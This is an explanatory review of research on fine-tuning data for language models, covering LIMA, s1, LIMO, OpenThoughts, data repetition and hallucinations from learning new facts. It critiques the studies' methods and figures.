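A test in the Olmo 3 report shows that a model's score can depend heavily on how its training data is formatted. To learn whether midtraining data should already have the chat template, the team ran short midtraining runs on Tülu 3's examples with and without it. The model scored 49.43 on GSM8K without the template and 0 with the template and its special tokens. Adding them also lowered the score on CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a program does, from 32.89 to 18.91.

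The scores had dropped because the model learned to write the special tokens in its answers and the scoring software could no longer find the final answer, not because the model had forgotten arithmetic. When the team kept the template but replaced the special tokens with ordinary text, GSM8K recovered to 46.02 and CRUXEval to 29.65. The team attributes the problem to tokens that the model had never seen in pretraining, and decided to separate the messages in midtraining data with blank lines and introduce the special tokens only in SFT.

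A change in training data can move a benchmark score by almost 50 points even when it mostly changes how the model writes its answers. The same thing could happen on a smaller scale in many comparisons of base models with fine-tuned ones, where it would be much harder to notice.

### Moving reasoning data into pretraining

Some developers add this data even earlier. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists Nvidia's Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, a set of questions and conversations in the style of SFT data, among the sources for 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining. Instella-MoE's developers then midtrained the model on the Olmo 3 mix, so both stages included instruction data and traces. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding reasoning and agent data later, in the last 0.9 trillion of about 12 trillion tokens, while extending the length of text the model can handle.

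Whether the early start matters is a question for a controlled experiment, and pretraining experiments are expensive. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, ran one with four models of 8 billion parameters, which they pretrained from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One model saw only general pretraining text. For the other three, reasoning data in question-and-answer form made up 20% of the tokens:

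- One used Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, a broad set of 336 billion tokens with examples of very uneven quality and depth.
- One used the long traces of OpenThoughts3.
- One used the two sets combined.

Akter and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on OpenThoughts3. They also gave the model without early reasoning data twice as much fine-tuning to see whether it could catch up.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after SFT on OpenThoughts3 |
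|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with twice the SFT data | – | 34.0 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Broad set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The columns use different tests, and those after SFT are harder, so the averages aren't comparable across a row. Within each column, every model with early reasoning data did better than the one without. The gap grew after SFT and remained after reinforcement learning. At that point, the model pretrained on both sets averaged 56.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 37.9 for the one without early reasoning data. On the 2024 AIME, they scored 45.2% and 12.3%.

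From this, Akter and colleagues conclude that SFT can't make up for the lack of reasoning data in pretraining. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that doubling the SFT data wasn't enough. A fifth of a trillion tokens is 200 billion, many times the estimated size of Dolci Think. Even with its extra SFT, the catch-up model got far fewer than 200 billion tokens of reasoning data. Akter and colleagues frame the problem as dividing a fixed amount of reasoning data between the two stages, but the total isn't fixed in this comparison.

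The paper also overstates how much the extra fine-tuning helped. It reports a gain of 7.4 points over a baseline of 26.6, but that baseline appears to be an average over several SFT sets. With OpenThoughts3 alone, the same model scored 29.9, so the gain from doubling was about four points. The smaller gain strengthens the paper's argument, since it makes catching up by fine-tuning look even slower.

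Subject matter may also explain the result. The broad set is 56% maths, 17% code and 27% science and general reasoning. A model trained on 200 billion tokens about these subjects should improve at them even if the text contains little step-by-step reasoning. To separate the two explanations, the experiment would need a model trained on ordinary prose about the same subjects, such as textbooks.

Before SFT, the model pretrained on the broad set beat the OpenThoughts3 model by nine points, which is the basis for a further finding that variety matters most in pretraining. But repetition may have hurt the OpenThoughts3 model as much as the lack of variety did. OpenThoughts3 responses stop at about 16,000 tokens, so the whole set can't hold much more than 19 billion, and filling 200 billion tokens would take at least ten passes over the same examples. The model with the broad set could fill its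 share without repeating anything.

Akter and colleagues found the opposite for SFT. The three models with early reasoning data averaged 45.0 after SFT on OpenThoughts3 and 31.5 after SFT on the broad set. They attribute the gap to quality, but answer length could explain much of it. They also took the model pretrained on the broad set and fine-tuned it on only the broad-set examples with answers longer than 4,096 tokens. It averaged 42.7, compared with 32.8 after fine-tuning on the unfiltered set. Doubling the unfiltered data barely changed the average, at 33.0, and lowered the maths score from 28.4 to 23.5.

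Long answers weren't better on every benchmark. On IFEval, the same model scored 57.6 after SFT on the unfiltered set and 39.9 after SFT on the long answers.

Ettinger and colleagues also found that more fine-tuning data can make a model worse. Their finished Think SFT model's performance fell when they trained it further on traces from Qwen3-32B, one of the stronger open reasoning models. The traces were still useful in preference tuning, where the team paired each one with a response from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. This raised the smaller Think model's score on AIME 2024 from 69.6% to 74.6%.

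## Experiments on how many examples are needed and which ones

By 2023, some instruction datasets had millions of examples, but Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used 1,000 in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model at the time, and did no preference tuning or reinforcement learning afterwards. Their examples totaled about 750,000 tokens, less than a thousandth of the estimated size of Dolci Instruct.

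They wanted varied questions, with answers in a consistent style. They took 400 highly rated answers from Stack Exchange, leaving out any that used the first person or mentioned other answers. They added 200 wikiHow articles, 150 pieces from a Reddit creative-writing forum and 50 tasks from an existing instruction dataset, and wrote the remaining 200 answers themselves.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

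Zhou and colleagues used the small dataset to test their superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining". They propose that alignment, their term for turning the model into a helpful assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a text in the style of an exam paper, a forum troll or a patient expert. If the hypothesis is right, fine-tuning only has to select the expert, so a small set of examples should be enough.

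Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA, which they had fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, by showing crowd workers 300 prompts, each with a response from LIMA and one from another model. The workers picked the better response or called it a tie. LIMA won or tied on 43% of prompts against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003, all in their April 2023 versions. It also tended to beat a LLaMA model of the same size fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

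Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's responses by hand. They rated half of them excellent, and six failed to do what the prompt asked. The model was weaker where it had few training examples. Only 13 of the 1,000 training prompts were harmful or malevolent, paired with partial or full refusals, and LIMA responded safely to six of ten malicious test prompts. Adding 30 handwritten conversations to the training data greatly improved its dialogue, which fits the idea that the model mostly needed to be shown what to do.

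In further tests, ChatGPT rated the helpfulness of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's responses from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers filtered for quality and style raised the average rating by half a point compared with training on 2,000 unfiltered answers. Adding more examples of the same kind brought little improvement.

### Why ratings level off before test scores do

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that this evidence came mostly from chat, where an assistant's style matters a great deal. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on maths, code, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts. They used 0, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, as far as each dataset's size allowed, made three passes over the data, and scored the models' answers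 on benchmarks.

Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

The constant b depends on the model and the task. If b is 5, ten times as many examples multiply accuracy by 10^(1/5), or about 1.58. A model that scores 20% with 100 examples would then score about 32% with 1,000 and 50% with 10,000. A law like this can only hold over a limited range, because accuracy can't pass 100%. Each curve also has at most six points, but the scores clearly didn't level off at 1,000 examples. The fit was less regular for instruction following than for maths, code and multi-fact questions.

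They also compared 1,000 LIMA examples with 1,000 examples made for the task, using Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o judged pairs of responses, using the same prompt as Zhou and colleagues.

| | Trained on LIMA's examples | Trained on the task's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K maths problems | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o prefers this model's response, GSM8K | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Accuracy on multi-fact questions | 21% | 36% |
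| GPT-4o prefers this model's response, multi-fact questions | 20% | 57% |

The GSM8K rows suggest that preference is a poor measure of maths ability. From these percentages, GPT-4o, the judge, must have preferred a wrong answer to a correct one on at least 16% of the problems. It seems to have favoured the fuller, chattier response. On the multi-fact questions, its preferences did agree with accuracy.

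This helps explain why LIMA's ratings levelled off early. A model's responses can look right after very little training, and a rater who doesn't check the arithmetic will then see no further improvement. To test this, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o label the mistakes in wrong answers. Formatting mistakes had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the training set grew to its full size.

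The paper also reports that the total number of mistakes correlates very closely with the number of reasoning mistakes, with an r² of 0.98 for maths. This correlation is weak evidence compared with the counts themselves, because the r² for formatting mistakes was also 0.93 and the comparison covers only a handful of models.

One of the paper's own results fits the original hypothesis quite well. To study new knowledge, Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's stated knowledge cutoff. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After fine-tuning on multi-fact questions that contained none of this news, it answered 32% correctly. The extra correct answers must have come from guesses or from knowledge the model already contained but hadn't been using.

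The benchmark results therefore refute the claim that a small set of examples is enough for any task. They don't show where the improved reasoning came from, and Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned to apply an existing ability more effectively. The original hypothesis is too vague to settle this question, so later researchers tried to measure how much information fine-tuning adds.

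### A thousand reasoning traces

In early 2025, two groups made the same argument about reasoning, where it seemed much less likely to hold.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,029 questions and had a Gemini reasoning model answer them. They removed failed requests and badly formatted examples, which left 51,581. They then removed every question that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already answer, which left 24,496. To choose from these, they repeatedly picked a subject area at random and then a question from it, favouring questions with long reasoning traces. The final 1,000 examples cover 50 areas and include 384 taken directly from sources they considered especially good.

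They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set in 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. They also controlled how long the model reasoned with a method they call budget forcing. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and adds "Wait", so the model has to continue.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 817 maths problems selected from tens of millions. They dropped problems that a 7-billion-parameter maths model solved within a few attempts, then kept only those that DeepSeek-R1 and other strong reasoning models often got wrong. They sampled from the remaining problems across areas of maths.

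The table also includes DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None added | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | – |
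| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

The fine-tuning that produced s1 raised the number of AIME 2024 problems solved from eight to 15, and budget forcing added two more. The test has only 30 problems, but scores also rose on MATH and GPQA Diamond, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

Ye and colleagues report a larger improvement on AIME, from 6.5% to 57.1%, but the 6.5% is the score of an earlier model trained on about 100 times as much data. Muennighoff and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 26.7% before any reasoning data was added, so much of the 50-point gap reflects the poor quality of the larger dataset. Earlier maths datasets also contained mostly short solutions, so the two models differ in the kind of response they were trained on as well as the number of examples.

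The choice of questions mattered in s1. Selecting 1,000 examples at random, by longest trace, or only for variety lowered the AIME score by around 30% on average. Training on the full pool of 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the selected 1,000. Correct answers seem to have mattered less. An automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of the answers in the dataset, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. They later released s1.1, which, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, replaces the Gemini traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1. The grader still accepted only 63.0% of the answers in that version.

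### OpenThoughts: over 1,000 experiments

Guha and colleagues tested such choices more systematically for OpenThoughts3. For each option, they built a dataset of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and averaged the model's scores on eight maths, code and science benchmarks. They used the best option at each step as the starting point for the next. They ran more than 1,000 experiments in total.

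With so many comparisons, some options will win by chance. Guha and colleagues guarded against this by setting aside four benchmarks until the end. The step-by-step method also relies on the choices not affecting each other. For example, they chose the question sources using answers from DeepSeek-R1, then switched to QwQ-32B as the teacher, so another set of sources might have worked better with the new teacher.

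**Question sources.** With the same teacher and number of examples, the best source of code questions led to an overall average of 38.8 and the worst to 21.6. Questions written by people had no consistent advantage over synthetic ones.

Combining the two best code sources gave an average score of 41.3, compared with 39.9 for the best one alone and 36.4 for the top 16. Guha and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than variety. But they added sources in order of rank, so the average quality of the sources fell as the mix grew. The experiment therefore shows that adding mediocre sources hurts, but not whether 16 equally good sources would be worse than two.

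**Filtering questions.** The filters for difficulty and answer length raised the average score by four points for maths and six for code compared with random selection. This effect is smaller than Muennighoff and colleagues found with 1,000 examples, perhaps because a set of 31,600 contains plenty of hard questions even without a filter.

With the total fixed at 31,600 examples, a model trained on 16 answers to each of fewer than 2,000 questions did about as well as one trained on many more questions with one answer each. In science, with exact duplicates removed, the averages were 36.2 for 16 answers and 35.0 for one, with standard errors of about half a point. In maths, four answers per question did best and 16 came second. The main benefit is that a developer can get at least 16 times as many examples from a good collection of questions just by running the teacher model again.

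**Filtering answers.** To compare filters fairly, the team generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter and sampled 31,600 from what remained.

| Filter for maths answers | Average on all eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None, with all 63,200 examples | 41.9 |
| Random half | 41.6 |
| Shortest answers | 41.1 |
| Answers that GPT judged correct | 40.0 |
| No long paragraphs | 38.0 |

Training on answers that GPT judged correct gave an average 1.6 points lower than training on a random half. Filtering for correctness probably removes many of the hardest questions, since the teacher is most likely to fail on those. Doubling the number of examples added only 0.3 points (top row).

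Students averaged 44.2 when QwQ-32B was the maths teacher, compared with 41.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and 30.6 for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. As the code teacher, QwQ-32B led DeepSeek-R1 by 1.9 points. But when the training data was all maths, DeepSeek-R1's students scored higher on code than QwQ-32B's, with 14.9 against 10.9.

The experiments don't explain why the weaker model was the better teacher. One possible reason is that QwQ-32B's text is closer to what the student would write, since both models come from Alibaba's Qwen team. Yu and colleagues describe methods that use a similar idea, choosing the teacher responses that the student already gives the highest probability.

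### From 316 examples to 1.2 million

Guha and colleagues tested the winning choices on sets of 316 to 31,600 examples, and larger sets generally produced higher scores. They then built the full set of 1.2 million examples and trained OpenThinker3-7B on it. The model averaged 55.3 on 12 benchmarks, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model.

The scores of four successive datasets on AIME 2025 show that size was only part of the reason:

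| Dataset | Examples | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 12.7 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 25.3 |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 38.7 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 53.3 |

The last step added only 20% more examples but raised the score by almost 15 points, so most of that gain must come from better questions and the new teacher.

To compare OpenThoughts3 with the small curated sets, Guha and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on s1.1 and LIMO. OpenThoughts3 scored higher across dataset sizes on AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. It was also tested at sizes far beyond the thousand or so examples in the other two.

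This is strong evidence that 1,000 examples are not enough for a model of this size. It is weaker evidence against the original s1 and LIMO results, which used a model more than four times as large. Muennighoff and colleagues had also removed the questions that two Qwen models could answer, and the remaining questions could suit a 32-billion-parameter model but be too hard for a smaller one.

### More examples or more passes

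A dataset of 1,000 examples can mean thousands of training steps if each example is used several times. The s1 model was trained for five passes over its data, and LIMO for 15. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) separated dataset size from the number of training steps by fixing the total at 51,200 updates, with one example per update. The datasets ranged from 51,200 traces used once to 400 traces used 128 times each. The traces came from Dolci Think and were at most 10,000 tokens long.

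The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA.

| Passes | Different traces | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Training Olmo 3 for 128 passes over 400 traces beat a single pass over 51,200 traces by 12 to 26 points, depending on the benchmark. Kopiczko and colleagues used the learning rate that worked best for the single pass, so the comparison didn't favour repetition. But 128 passes was too many for the Qwen models. Qwen3-4B did best with eight passes and had lost most of the gain by 128.

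The improvement stopped roughly when a model had memorised its training data. After one pass, Olmo 3's most likely next token matched the training trace 75.7% of the time. This rose to 98% after 16 passes and 100% after 32.

Much of the gain came from the model learning to finish its responses. On GPQA, the Olmo 3 model trained for one pass finished only 244 of 792 responses, even with room for 30,000 tokens, while the model trained for 16 passes finished 781. Among finished responses, accuracy was 43.0% after one pass, 45.7% after four and 40.6% after 16.

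These figures don't show whether repetition only taught the model to stop or also improved its accuracy on harder questions. A model that finishes 31% of its attempts probably finishes the easier ones, so similar accuracy across almost all attempts could reflect some improvement on the harder questions.

More traces still helped when the number of passes stayed the same. In a separate test with maths traces from Qwen3-8B, Olmo 3 averaged 26.1 after 16 passes over 400 examples and 35.5 after 16 passes over 1,600. With a much weaker teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, the same increase raised the average only from 20.6 to 20.8. The paper's title therefore applies to a fixed number of updates. A developer who can run more updates gains from good new traces as well as from repetition.

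Kopiczko and colleagues also sorted the stronger teacher's traces by whether the final answer was correct. After 16 passes, the model trained on traces with wrong answers scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, and the model trained on traces with correct answers scored 37.3%. They suggest the wrong traces come from harder problems. Because the two sets contain different questions, this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of errors than experiments that deliberately corrupt the traces.

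O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They work at Baseten, which fine-tunes models for customers, and used four customer datasets without reasoning traces. Increasing the number of distinct examples from 5,000 to 15,000 lowered the loss on held-out examples by about 20% on one dataset and 8% on another, with little difference between Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They also tested replacing repeated passes with new examples, such as using 5,000 new examples instead of a second pass over the same 5,000. This lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons. Beyond about two passes, the loss rose again. They recommend adding new examples and stopping near two passes.

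### How much the results conflict

The groups disagree about passes largely because they measured different things. Kopiczko and colleagues also saw held-out loss rise as they repeated the data, while benchmark accuracy went up. In the Baseten experiments, an automatic judge rated the eight-pass models at least as highly as earlier versions on the customers' tasks, even though their loss was far above its minimum. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues had already found that held-out loss didn't predict the quality of LIMA's responses, and they chose a version from between the fifth and tenth passes by inspecting its output.

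Three quite different studies found that a model can get worse at predicting someone else's responses while its own stay good or improve. Once a model consistently writes in one way, it assigns low probability to other good ways of writing, which greatly increases held-out loss.

The main evidence for stopping early is a loss of instruction following. When O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned all of Qwen3-8B's parameters on a customer-support task, its IFEval accuracy fell from 78% before training to 73% after two passes and 34% after eight. Kopiczko and colleagues report that repetition caused no extra forgetting, but they tested this on MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. Such a test could miss a loss of instruction following because the model doesn't have to write anything. Their main results concern passes over long reasoning traces, while O'Neill and colleagues leave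 reasoning models to future work, so neither study shows that the other's advice is wrong for the kind of data the other used.

The results on dataset size can also be partly reconciled. In s1, increasing the training set from 1,000 examples to 59,000 barely improved the model, while OpenThoughts models kept improving up to 1.2 million. More than half of the larger s1 pool consisted of questions that the starting model or its smaller relative could already answer, or examples with technical faults. The 1,000-example model also scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, close to the 60.0% of its teacher, Gemini, so more traces from Gemini could help only a little. DeepSeek's distilled model, which is the same size, scored higher with a stronger teacher and 800,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could achieve that.

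Researchers have not settled which traces to choose. Yu and colleagues cite one study in which the length of a trace mattered more than the difficulty of its problem, and another in which very short and very long traces both did worse. In the second study, the best length was longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. If that holds, a single rule such as "keep the longest traces", which failed in s1, would work for some models and fail for others.

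### What pretraining has to provide

Ye and colleagues propose a version of the superficial alignment hypothesis for reasoning. They argue that a few hundred examples can bring out complex reasoning if pretraining has already supplied the knowledge and the model has room to reason at length. They point out that Llama 3 was trained on 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, which by their count is about twice Llama 2's entire training data.

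A calculation shows why the condition matters. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems when it works at length and 10% when it answers immediately, but works at length only once in 1,000 attempts. It will score about 10%. If fine-tuning makes it work at length 95% of the time, its score rises to 57.5%, although its accuracy with each approach is unchanged. A small dataset can do this because almost every trace in it demonstrates the same way of approaching a problem.

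Suppose a solution takes 20 steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete all 20 correctly about 1% of the time. To reach 67%, it has to get each step right 98% of the time. Checking its work may catch some errors, but only if the model can detect them. If it hasn't learned the necessary algebra, a thousand examples of the right approach won't cover enough of that algebra to teach it.

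The models in these experiments had already had a lot of relevant training. Muennighoff et al. and Ye et al. each started from an instruction-tuned model with strong maths scores. Olmo 3, one of the base models that Kopiczko et al. describe as a clean starting point, was trained on more than 2,000 times as much reasoning text in midtraining as their 400 traces contain. The traces may have brought back a way of working that the model had learned in midtraining.

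None of these studies removed the preparation and then tried a small dataset. The closest test is the pretraining experiment by Akter and colleagues, in which the model without early reasoning data stayed well behind the others after the same fine-tuning. Similarly, Raghavendra and colleagues found that, among existing models, those that started ahead on a task stayed ahead at every dataset size.

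Large post-training sets may themselves provide some of the missing preparation. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that post-training has become ordinary supervised learning on a huge scale. It proposes training a model from scratch on SFT data alone. If post-training only unlocks what pretraining taught, that model should fail on reasoning tasks. A success would show that a very large SFT set can teach reasoning, but not that 1,000 examples can. Dolci Think is big enough to serve as a small pretraining corpus, while LIMA's 750,000 tokens could do little more than show a model which of its existing abilities to use.

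## Experiments on what instruction data teaches

An ordinary fine-tuning run on instruction data doesn't show how much the model learns from the requests and how much from the responses. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this by fine-tuning two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama 2 and an early OLMo, on LIMA's responses alone, leaving the user's turn empty.

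### Answering without seeing a request

A language model judged whether each model's responses were better than those of a copy trained on LIMA's full instruction-response pairs. The win rates were corrected for response length, and two equally good models would each win half the time. Llama 2 trained on responses alone won 43.3% of the comparisons, while the base model won 2.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

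A response can reveal its request by rephrasing it at the start, as in "To make tiramisu". But fewer than 10% of LIMA's responses do this, and OLMo's win rate was still 43.3% after the team removed most of the rephrasing.

Base models seem to learn during pretraining which responses fit which requests. Researchers gave a model a request and compared the probability of the matching response with that of a response to some other request. The base Llama 2 gave the matching response the higher probability 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version. Both responses can still be very unlikely, because a base model may give some other continuation a much higher probability. Training on responses makes assistant-like answers more likely in general, and the model's existing ranking then makes a suitable one more likely than the others.

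A model can learn to follow general requests even when its training responses all come from one narrow task. Hewitt and colleagues also fine-tuned the base models on requests and responses from a single such task, then tested them on general requests.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 2 win rate | OLMo win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
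| Maths word problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When asked how the US states got their names, the recipe model gave a list of states and explanations, with hyphens like those in its ingredient lists. The chess model wrote out a chess game. The maths models answered general questions in ordinary prose but often ended with four hash signs and a whole number, which is how GSM8K marks a final answer.

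Narrow training taught these models to answer, but not well, since they still lost most comparisons with a properly instruction-tuned model. Getting a model to answer seems to require very little information. Hewitt and colleagues got a 24.4% win rate from Llama 2 without any training, by adjusting its probabilities with three handwritten rules. One rule made the end marker more likely as the response grew, another penalised repeated tokens, and the third raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 particular tokens. Dropping any one rule cut the win rate to between 10% and 16%.

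Midtraining for newer base models often includes instruction data, so the same result would be less surprising today. The early OLMo is the better test because its developers did not deliberately include any.

A later comparison also suggests that instruction tuning helps a model express what it can already do. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested whether OLMo 2 models could keep track of objects in a story. The instruction-tuned versions scored up to 52.4 points higher than the base models when answering a question. They did no better on an implicit measure of the same skill, and the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The instruction-tuned versions also went through preference tuning and reinforcement learning, so the differences may not come from instruction data alone.

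### Copying the teacher's manner

In 2023, many developers hoped to get more than this from instruction data. Anyone could collect ChatGPT's responses and fine-tune an open model on them, and early evaluations suggested that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA. The main dataset combined about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT responses from an existing research dataset, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

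About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which response. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Adding more imitation data didn't help.

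The raters had mostly responded to style. The table shows how closely the responses of an imitator trained on 150 million tokens resembled ChatGPT's. The last column compares two samples of ChatGPT's responses, which gives a rough upper limit on similarity.

| Measure | LLaMA before training | Imitator | ChatGPT, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
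| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's response | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

In one example, ChatGPT and a model trained to imitate it each explained how two machine-learning algorithms differ. Both answers had an overview, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's was mostly correct and the imitator's was completely wrong. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject would have had little reason to prefer one to the other.

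On Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20% before training and 15% after broad imitation of ChatGPT, which itself scored 31%. Gudibande and colleagues then had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the test's style, and LLaMA trained on these scored 27%. They conclude that imitating one task is much easier than imitating a model's general ability. Answer format probably explains part of both the drop and the gain. The scoring required an exact match, which penalises a chatty answer even when it is right, and 6,000 examples are unlikely to have covered many of the facts in the test.

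Raghavendra and colleagues later found the same gap between ratings and accuracy with Llama 3, when a GPT-4o judge preferred the worse of two maths models. But the broader pessimism about imitation hasn't held up. DeepSeek's distilled models and the OpenThoughts models improved greatly at maths and code by copying long reasoning traces. They also started from much stronger models than LLaMA, so the 2023 result applies mainly to ordinary chat responses and weak student models.

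Models trained to imitate ChatGPT also picked up some of its caution and wrote less toxic text. But Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) found in *When Style Breaks Safety* that fine-tuning on a fixed style can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests written in that style.

### Learning new facts

A teacher model that has learned more than its student will give responses containing facts the student has never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of training on such facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first had to determine which facts a model had already learned. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions with known answers, such as where a place is or who founded a company.

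They wrote ten prompts for each question, each opening with four randomly chosen example questions and answers. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question.

| Category | Rule | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer is correct with all ten prompts | 24% |
| Maybe known | It is correct with some of the prompts | 23% |
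| Weakly known | It is never correct, but at least one random sample is | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is correct | 36% |

They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown examples and trained for up to 50 passes. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. It did best on new questions after five to ten passes, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference.

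The harm came later, as the model memorised the unknown examples. With a training set that was half known and half unknown, accuracy on new questions fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes. With only unknown examples, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. The model trained only on unknown examples also fell from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions in the highly known category, so it had lost much of what it knew before fine-tuning.

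Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple equation to the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the fraction of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. In the half-and-half set, learning every unknown example makes U 0.5. The predicted fall is then 4.15 points, and the actual fall was 4.2.

Their explanation is that the model may have learned to give a specific answer whether or not it has grounds for one. One of the unknown questions was "Where is Benedict located?", with the answer "Hubbard County". Nothing the model knew led to that answer, but training still rewarded it for producing the name, and the data contained thousands of such examples. The model also made more errors on seven kinds of question that weren't in the training data. For example, learning unknown facts about where places are could cause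 errors about who founded a company. A change in general behaviour explains this more easily than confusion about places does.

Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" stopped accuracy from falling with further training. At its best point in training, the model answered only 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% for the model trained on the original answers.

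### Habit or interference

The original experiment used a single model, which is now old. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated it with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They trained the models on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested them on other highly known facts. The smallest Qwen model's accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they left those facts out, its accuracy stayed stable.

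The effect is real in newer models, but Kaplan and colleagues dispute the explanation that the model learns a habit of answering without knowledge. They invented facts about things with either realistic names or random identifiers. If the model were learning such a habit, both kinds of facts should do similar harm. Teaching a model that the fictional city of Bergadena is in Greece led to mistakes about real cities such as Milan, but teaching it facts about things with random identifiers caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts.

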